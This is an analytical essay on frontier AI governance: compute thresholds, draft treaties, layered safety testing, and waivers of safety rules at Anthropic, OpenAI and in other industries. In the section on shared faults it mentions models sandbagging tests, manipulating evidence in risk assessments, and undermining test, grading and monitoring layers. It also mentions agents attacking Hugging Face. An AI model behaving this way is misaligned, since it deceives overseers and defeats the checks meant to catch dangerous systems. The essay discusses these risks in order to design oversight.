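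Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At five times a year, compute grows tenfold in ln(10)/ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At four times a year, it takes about 20 months. A developer whose runs grow at the average rate therefore has roughly a year and a half between the European threshold and the Californian one. This is a useful warning, but shorter than the 20 months Anthropic needed for ASL-3. A developer can also skip the warning by making one very large run.

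Both jurisdictions apply a compute threshold first, then capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and it expressly allows several tiers. The European Code of Practice also calls on its signatories to define risk tiers, and a developer can contest the classification that brings its model under these duties. The compute threshold therefore determines which developers must look for dangers, which they mostly define themselves.

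Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In 2025 Raman and colleagues described 10²⁴ FLOP as below the frontier, 10²⁵ as at the frontier and 10²⁶ as above it. As training runs grow, a threshold set above every existing model ends up covering ordinary ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly. It cites the example of the AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the figure without the full Parliament's approval.

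### What a count of operations misses

A more serious problem is that training is becoming more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 25 months. The European threshold would then cover models about as capable as those the Californian one covers now, without any change in the law.

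Counting fine-tuning toward the total, as California does, makes little difference when developers add abilities with little compute after the main run. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, further weakens the connection between compute and ability. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability even though its own training run is far below the threshold. OpenAI handles this through testing. Its framework covers distilled models that show unexpectedly large gains in capability, but it ordinarily requires nothing more if the original model was below High.

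The training total does not include computation used when the model is run. Many models do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer before answering. The same model might fail a dangerous task with little computation and succeed with more, so a developer would have to test it with at least as much computation as a determined misuser could obtain. MIRI acknowledges many uncertainties about how computation after the main training run affects performance.

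### The Frontier and Horizon thresholds

A 2023 proposal for international control of AI training was meant to close some of these gaps, and it defined both of its thresholds by compute. Inspectors would have to oversee runs above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, while they were under way. The proposal would by default forbid runs above the higher one, the Horizon threshold.

The inspectors would work for governments or an international body and specialize in evaluating frontier training runs. None could have a past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at various points during training, with a fixed share of the run's compute budget set aside for oversight. They could pause the run at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. The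 precautions would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and other areas, though most of those standards did not exist yet. Below the Frontier threshold, testing could wait until after training, as long as it happened before the model's outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

The proposal would count all the computation in a run's history back to before September 2021, including the compute used for the model the developer started from, any models that generated its training data, and any models used to make those. A distilled model's total would therefore include its parent's compute. A developer could avoid this accounting by starting from random numbers and from data that provably existed before that date. Less precise arithmetic would count for less, with a 4-bit multiplication counting as 0.7 of a standard operation and a 64-bit one as 1.33.

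Both limits would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. If researchers discovered a more efficient way to train models, a neutral international board of experts could vote to cut the limits under a very rapid but formal procedure.

A daily rise of 0.1%, for example, would raise the limits by 44% in a year. If algorithms also became three times more efficient that year, the largest permitted run would grow 4.3-fold in effective compute unless the board acted. The limits loosen by default under this schedule, so the experts have to keep voting to stop it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the limit rises only once a condition is met. This puts the burden on those who want larger runs, but someone has to judge whether the condition is met.

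To exceed the Horizon threshold, a developer would have to convince a supermajority of the expert board that its safety mechanisms were adequate, and the representatives of all the states party to the rules would have to agree unanimously. This permission is a waiver because the ban would still bind everyone else. A time limit on the waiver could cover only the training run, since the trained model would still exist after the waiver ended.

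Unanimity makes such a waiver hard to get. Suppose each of ten parties is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. All ten would agree only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If seven votes were enough, the same parties would approve the waiver 99% of the time. With twenty parties, the chance of unanimity falls to 12%. Requiring unanimity also protects strongly against mistaken approvals. If a run were dangerous and each of the ten parties had an independent 50% chance of wrongly approving it, all ten would approve it about once in a thousand cases, compared with 17% of cases if seven votes were enough.

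Real governments would not decide independently. If they all relied on the same safety case, they would tend to approve or refuse together, which would raise the chance of approval above 35% but also the chance of a collective mistake. A government could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's lead in AI, or demand something in return for its consent. Most developers would probably treat the Horizon threshold as a ban.

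### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI with similar layers and explicit numbers.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with all code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The developer may use only listed techniques, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause |
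| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the Californian one. A training run at this limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much compute. MIRI does not believe today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing, which would use up part of the buffer.

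The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer that stayed within the hardware limit would take a long time to break the training limit.

Finding larger hidden clusters is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before preventing misuse of known chips or tracking new ones does. MIRI concedes that its 16-chip limit probably cannot be monitored reliably. If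 a treaty sets its first layer too low to monitor reliably, that layer will mostly restrain those who report honestly.

The draft lets the technical body authorize exceptions, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carveout can permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. The wording seems to allow both exemptions for whole classes of activity and waivers for single runs.

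Each member of an executive council, at first only the United States and China, can veto an exception. If each of the two is 90% likely to accept, both would accept 81% of the time, whereas ten parties with the same odds would all accept 35% of the time. A veto rule also favors the applicant more than a rule requiring every member's approval, because the exception goes through if members do nothing. But the listed exceptions cover activities that the treaty's officials consider safe, while the Horizon rule would have let a developer argue for a dangerous kind of run by citing its safeguards.

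The two designs also differ in how they lower the limits. In the 2023 proposal, the experts' vote was enough to lower one. In the MIRI draft, the director-general can change a threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Because the council acts by consensus, either country could restore the old limit by withholding its approval.

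*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several other treaty proposals that use the upper threshold to change who may train models. Bilge would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety mechanisms exist. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. These designs exempt the joint project from a limit that binds everyone else, which leaves open who would restrain it.

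### Whether more layers mean more safety

Adding layers can greatly reduce risk. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models, and a model gets safeguards if either test catches it. If the misses are independent, the two tests together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous models.

Suppose that a shared fault defeats both tests in 5% of cases, while each test still misses 10% overall. In the other 95% of cases, each test must miss a fraction q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053. The share that both tests miss is 0.05 + 0.95q², or about 5.3%, more than five times the earlier figure. A third test with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.0%. Halving the rate of the shared fault would reduce it to 3.1% with just two tests.

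Shared faults are easy to find in AI testing. Under-elicitation can affect both the quick tests and the expensive ones. A model might also recognize tests and deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and warns that they could manipulate the evidence. If a developer used the same model to write its tests, mark them and monitor its safeguards, a fault in that model could undermine all three layers.

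Layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A model that hides its abilities in tests cannot change how much compute was used to train it, and a test may catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. OpenAI applied the same principle to its research network after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It designed new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to give an intruder internet access.

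Some sequences of tests miss more dangerous models than a single test would. If the second test is only for models that the first has flagged, a dangerous model goes undetected if it passes either one. With two independent tests that each miss 10%, the sequence misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. It also raises fewer false alarms, because if each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, only 1% of them fail both. Compute thresholds always work this way, because a model below the threshold never reaches the tests they trigger. OpenAI's automated tests can work this way too, since the Safety Advisory Group may end the inquiry when the scores are low. The first layer therefore has to be much more sensitive than the later ones. If it missed 1% of dangerous models instead of 10%, the sequence would miss about 11%.

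Layers can also fail together if the same person may waive them all. An executive who can postpone the tests, accept weaker safeguards and lift the stop might do all three at once to meet a single deadline. A rule-maker can guard against this by giving different people the power to waive each layer, much as the 2023 proposal required both experts and governments to approve a run above the Horizon threshold.

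## Whether to allow waivers, and on what conditions

Dividing the power to waive a safety buffer only makes sense if somebody should have that power. Some people who want strict limits on AI training would give it to nobody. Others think a rule without exceptions won't last once it becomes expensive to obey. Most of the useful evidence comes from fields outside AI where waivers have been in use for decades.

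### The argument against any exception

A dispute about international limits produced the clearest case against exceptions. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. A related plan would exempt one organization, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would do in a single secure facility the research that everyone else had to stop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The argument against that exemption has four steps:

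1. The cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely.
2. The danger is that the system escapes human control, which could happen whoever builds it and whatever security surrounds it.
3. If the cap is so low that crossing it is clearly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects.
4. If the cap is so high that nobody knows whether crossing it is safe, the consortium can't cross it safely either.

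Nobody should have an exemption, partly for political reasons. People might accept a ban that applies to everyone, but they are much less likely to accept one that lets a supposedly more responsible group build the dangerous AI.

Step 3 is a prediction about governments and is probably correct. But if crossing the cap were safe, letting a country cross it would do harm only indirectly, later, when the next country asked to go a little further.

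Steps 3 and 4 also leave out the most common case, in which the cap includes a buffer and each crossing carries a small risk. Suppose each training run above the cap has a 1% risk of disaster. If twelve companies make one such run each, and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 11%, compared with 1% if only one organization makes a single run. Limiting who may cross therefore reduces the danger even if every operator is equally careless.

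The argument depends most on step 2, which is true of some dangers and false of others. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an example in which the danger depends on the developer's precautions, a model that could help people build biological weapons. A developer that could block such uses and keep terrorists from stealing the weights could go on selling the model. A developer that could do neither should not have the model in use at all. At the other extreme, METR describes AI that could cause human extinction. Adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and a developer might have to pause indefinitely.

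Step 2 is nearly true in that extreme case, because nobody can say which precautions would work. If an applicant can't name a measure that would contain the danger, a waiver authority has good reason to refuse outright, because it would have no safety measure to require in return.

The argument is also stronger against the consortium's exemption than against a waiver. The exemption would be permanent and cover the most dangerous work in the field, whereas a waiver might let one company finish a filter two weeks late.

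### The argument for a lawful exit

Defenders of waivers argue that when a rule becomes very burdensome, a developer that can't get a waiver can still amend the rule, reinterpret it or breach it, and that these are usually worse for the public than a waiver.

METR's original idea for company safety policies included an exception, because METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones moved ahead as fast as they could. A developer could continue past its own limits if it thought the risks from other companies were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

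This clause is demanding because few companies would want to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe. But the developer grants itself permission, and METR set no time limit.

Anthropic adopted a narrower exit clause in 2023 and widened it in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. It does not appear to have used either version.

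### What happened at Anthropic

On three occasions Anthropic's rules and its plans came into conflict, or nearly did, and each time it changed the rules.

The first was minor. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests. In the same round, it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic disclosed both lapses that October, concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

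A waiver would have handled the three-day delay better than adding three months to the interval. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises about 2% in three days and 73% in three months. Anthropic could have given itself three extra days in writing and kept the three-month rule for the next model. The longer interval may still have been a good idea, but it needed a separate argument because it applied to every future model.

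The second change, on 14 May 2025, came at a more awkward time. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights eight days before it first activated that standard, for Claude Opus 4. The deadline can't have been a complete surprise. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it had begun preparing before any model needed the protections because it expected that one soon would.

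Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote also excluded every employee who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger at this level was amateurs getting help with weapons, and that theft was not a large part of that danger. Critics replied that hackers often get in through an employee's account, and that a model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread to dangerous people. They also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter, partly because they didn't know how many employees the new exclusion covered.

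The policy had no procedure for saying that one control was missing and would be ready in six weeks. Anthropic could use interim measures only if they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. If it couldn't manage that, it had promised to withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, to delete the weights. Amending the policy was much easier. Under the 2024 rules quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them, and the company published the new text before it took effect.

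A waiver would have been clearly better than an amendment if Anthropic did not meet the old standard, because a waiver would have identified the gap and set a date for closing it. If the company sincerely thought the old standard was too strict, an amendment was appropriate, but the timing was a mistake. A rule against amending a standard in the last month or two before its first use would have removed much of the suspicion.

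Readers can also miss an amendment. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, including its warning-sign tests, by the time the company reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise without flagging it in the main version history. A comparison document linked from the same page showed the change. A waiver would at least have required Anthropic to record in writing that the work was late.

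### The dropped pledge to pause

The third and largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Even an extensive laboratory trial of the biological risk was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, as politicians prioritized competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

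Competition was the reason for all of this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in remarks carried by Futurism that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people had relied on the pledge, that Anthropic had benefited from their trust, and that future agreements between companies and governments would be harder. Thezvi also pointed out that the old policy's exit applied only when another developer went first and Anthropic's added risk was small. Under the new policy, Anthropic might be the first to cross a threshold. Chris Painter, the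 director of METR, liked the new emphasis on public risk reports. But according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits rationalizes one small step after another.

Even so, thezvi thought it was better to abandon the pledge openly than to change it silently just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They compared keeping the pledge and actually pausing, keeping it and invoking the exit when necessary, and dropping it and explaining why. They preferred the third option. The second would have given Anthropic a constant incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when this was untrue.

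It is hard to see how a waiver could have solved this problem.

 

Anthropic expected the highest safeguards to stay out of reach for years, so it would have had to renew the waiver repeatedly, which amounts to amending the rule. Keeping the pledge would still have had the advantage of making the company justify each reduction in safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

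### Waivers at NASA

NASA has the best-documented history of waivers that went wrong. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas burned through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated, reported that NASA had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle in 1985 because of this damage. The constraint was supposed to prevent flights until someone had resolved the problem or justified flying anyway.

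The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety, and that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider them.

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven. Foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The tank had shed foam on many earlier flights, contrary to the design requirements, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that 3,233 of the 4,222 components in the shuttle's most critical categories had waivers, and that more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

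The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board's reasoning applies well to AI developers, whose executives also have release deadlines to meet.

The comparison fails in other ways. NASA recovered its boosters and could inspect the seals, so each flight left physical evidence of how close it had come to failure. An AI company that releases a model without a filter may never learn that someone nearly succeeded in misusing it. NASA also had a headquarters above the shuttle program, whereas only governments have authority over all the competing AI companies.

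### What ten quiet waivers prove

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, criticized NASA for treating successful flights as evidence that the seals were safe. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI waivers. If each waiver has a probability p of leading to a failure, and the waivers are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

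p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten waivers, p is about 26%, so ten waivers without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly one in four. The last column of the table shows the results if the true risk is 2% per waiver.

| Waivers without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded | Chance of at least one failure in that many waivers, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
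| 24 | 12% | 38% |
| 50 | 6% | 64% |
| 149 | 2% | 95% |

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had granted six waivers and flown 24 shuttle missions safely. A waiver authority would need 149 waivers without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 2%, and if the rate really were 2%, it would very probably have had a failure by then.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a practice is safe. Suppose an official thinks the risk of an incident per waiver is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Ten waivers would pass without incident 99% of the time if the risk were 0.1%, and 82% of the time if it were 2%. After ten such waivers, the official should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only 55%.

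A record of real AI waivers without incident would give even less reassurance. A thief might copy a model's weights during a waiver and use them a year later, so a waiver can seem harmless when it was not. Models also improve, so ten harmless waivers for weaker models are little evidence that an eleventh, for a stronger model, would be safe.

### Nuclear plants and banks

Nuclear regulation shows that a waiver system can be strict and still be useful. The operator of an American reactor has to follow detailed technical specifications, and has to shut the plant down if a safety component stays out of service too long. If a shutdown would add risk or serve no safety purpose, for example when a repair needs only a few more hours, the operator can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a notice of enforcement discretion. This works like a waiver, because the operator has to ask in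 advance and the permission has a time limit.

Senior NRC staff at the regional office or headquarters make the decision. A regional notice normally lasts no more than 14 days. If the problem needs a permanent solution, headquarters can issue a notice that lasts until an amendment to the plant's license is processed. The operator must propose compensating measures and show that continued operation brings no net increase in radiological risk. NRC guidance gives a figure for the added probability of reactor core damage, about five in ten million. The agency expects to use these notices infrequently, and in recent years it has issued no more than a handful a year for a fleet of more than 90 reactors.

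The notice also does not excuse whatever caused the problem. If the component failed because of poor maintenance, the NRC can still penalize the operator for that. AI rules should do the same. Otherwise, a developer could neglect a safeguard and then plead that it had run out of time.

AI regulators could not copy the nuclear risk calculation, because nuclear engineers have decades of operating data and detailed models of how plants fail, while AI companies struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Shutting down a reactor can also be hazardous, whereas postponing a product launch usually isn't. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or security teams already depend on might be hazardous too.

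Banking offers a different warning, because banks were reluctant to use the flexibility they had. Since the 2008 financial crisis, international rules have required banks to hold capital above their minimum requirements so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a downturn. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, regulators told banks to use these buffers, and some regulators reduced the size of the buffer they required. The Bank of England cut one buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year.

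Many banks held on to the capital anyway. In its 2021 review of the pandemic, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, found signs that banks closer to their buffer requirements had lent less than others. Using a buffer can restrict a bank's dividends and make investors nervous, and banks did not know how soon they would have to rebuild the capital. Government support also kept losses lower than many had feared, so some banks did not need to use their buffers.

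Unlike the banks, an AI developer has a financial incentive to use a waiver, which lets it launch earlier and earn more. But it might share their fear of how a public request would look. If developers can avoid that embarrassment by reinterpreting a rule, they will. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing waiver terms in advance and treating undisclosed departures much more harshly than disclosed ones.

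### The conditions of a sound waiver

These cases suggest seven conditions. The table applies them to the hypothetical developer whose weapons filter will be ready on 15 March, two weeks after it wants to launch.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | In the filter case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Almost every model in the buffer qualifies | The developer shows why the filter is late and what harm a delay would do |
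| Narrow scope | Permission spreads to other models and duties | One model, for vetted customers, with every other safeguard in place |
| Expiry | The waiver becomes the new rule | Access ends on 15 March unless the filter is working |
| Compensating measures | The public bears all the added risk | A cruder filter blocks most laboratory biology, and staff review flagged conversations daily |
| Written record | Senior people don't know the waiver exists, as at NASA | The authority publishes its decision and reasons before the launch |
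| A decider who does not gain | Safety competes with the schedule | The person deciding has no shares, bonus or budget that depends on the launch |
| Later review | Old waivers pile up unexamined | In April, a reviewer checks for misuse and finds out why the filter was late |

The stated ground for a waiver needs the most care. A rival's launch date is as weak a ground as the claim that a model is probably not dangerous, since a competitive industry nearly always has a rival about to launch. A filter fault that the developer discovered last week is a better ground, because the authority can check it and few other developers will have the same excuse.

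An expiry date on a waiver works only if the developer can reverse what it did under the waiver. A company can cut off customers' access to a model when the waiver expires, but it can't take back weights it has published. An authority should therefore refuse to waive rules about publishing weights, even briefly. It should be nearly as reluctant to waive security rules, because a single theft during the waiver can't be undone.

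The authority also has to watch the total risk from waivers. If each waiver carries a 0.5% risk of serious failure, ten carry a risk of about 5%. An authority that wanted to keep the annual risk to that level could grant no more than ten a year, even if every request looked reasonable by itself. The 0.5% would be a guess, but writing it down would let a reviewer compare it with what happened. A fixed annual limit would also make developers compete for waivers, giving them some reason to ask only when the need was serious.

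When a developer asks for the same waiver a third time, the authority should stop granting it and make the rule-maker decide whether to keep the rule. A limit like this would probably have caught the shuttle waivers by the second or third flight. It would not have helped with Anthropic's pledge to pause, which needed a public decision about whether it was still right.

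## Waivers decided inside the company

Among the conditions for a sound waiver, companies have the most trouble ensuring that whoever grants it does not gain from it. When a developer wants to relax one of its own safety rules, the decision usually falls to executives who also want to release the model. Companies seldom call this a waiver. The word doesn't appear in Anthropic's July 2026 policy or OpenAI's 2025 framework, where equivalent decisions go by names such as "deviations" or accepting "residual risks". Readers therefore have to check whose approval each decision needs to find out who can waive a rule.

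### How Anthropic approves its own risks

Anthropic's latest policy appears to be version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Specialists at the company draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the training or release that depends on it. They then send their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

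Ordinarily, two people who work for the company decide on a waiver. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, receives reports of violations, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An officer who interprets a requirement leniently can make a waiver unnecessary. Staff can bypass the officer by reporting a violation anonymously to another executive, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

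The rules are stricter when Anthropic makes a marginal-risk argument. If it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose that risk anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

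This is the strongest check in the policy, because people outside management have to consent. But it applies only if the argument's role is major, and the officer who interprets the policy presumably decides that. The board and the Trust would have to approve a report that relied on competitors' models, but not one that supported the same release with a more confident estimate of Anthropic's own safeguards. The rule therefore gives management a reason to be overconfident about those safeguards. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe a similar problem in the old policy, under which Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

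The approval rule also has a gap in timing, because it covers only Risk Reports and Anthropic does not publish one with every release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis, which the rule does not cover.

### Departures that Anthropic reports later

The closest thing to a waiver in Anthropic's policy is a clause in which the company promises either to keep its safeguards as described in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. The company should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this commitment does not cover temporary changes.

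A temporary departure under this clause needs no advance permission, end date or compensating measure, and the public may learn of it very late. Suppose the developer with the unfinished weapons filter followed the same rule, launching on 1 March and adding the filter on 15 March. A Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 30 March could stop at 28 February and omit the launch. The next report might not come until the end of September. Outsiders would then learn of the two-week departure seven months after it began, provided the company considered it noteworthy.

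Late reporting still has some value. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and some of them would notice if it left out a departure they knew about. A series of reports might also show that the same safeguard was late every time. But the clause meets few of the conditions for a sound waiver. A modest improvement would be to require management to notify the Trust within a few days of any departure that increases risk and to give a date for ending it.

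### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company announced it in 2023 and gave it the power to choose some of the board's directors, and eventually a majority, so that some directors' positions would not depend on investors. Anthropic also said at the time that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

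The Trust's powers over safety decisions are narrower than its power over the board. Under version 3.4, Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly and sends them each Risk Report along with staff criticism of it. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an external review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it chooses. They can also declare that the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the report, which forces an external review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

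The trustees can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. They cannot directly block an ordinary release or a temporary departure from a safeguard, and they cannot veto a change in the policy, which the board approves "in consultation with" the Trust. If the trustees refused to approve such a report, the board could therefore, in principle, abolish the approval rule over their objection. Anthropic would have to publish the new text by the day it took effect, and the trustees could respond by choosing different directors, though that would take longer than a product launch.

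External reviews may also come too late to affect a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good, so a dangerous departure from a safeguard would pass if Anthropic had reported it correctly.

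Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They were writing about version 3.0, before the trustees could demand a review. Management can no longer block an outside assessment that the trustees want, which addresses part of the complaint. Williams and Freund also suggested that Anthropic require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. This would be easy to add and would remove the incentive to play down marginal-risk arguments, but version 3.4 does not include it.

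### OpenAI's chain

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that remains despite the safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or designate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

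OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions or order a different course. In September 2024, the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so the committee can act only if it learns of a problem in time.

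| Decision | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a model's remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Trust afterwards | Chief executive or a designate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse it |
| Rely heavily on a marginal-risk argument | The board and the Trust must also approve | No extra approval |
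| Depart from a safeguard for a time | No advance approval; Anthropic reports noteworthy cases later | No separate procedure; the chief executive or a designate makes all final decisions |
| Change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a designate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that at OpenAI the person who can accept a risk can also change the rule that makes it a problem, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive needs the board's approval before changing the rule.

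OpenAI also routinely considers marginal risk in its decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards for any release, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is reasonable, because a safeguard does less good if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But it means a marginal-risk argument can influence a decision without involving anyone new.

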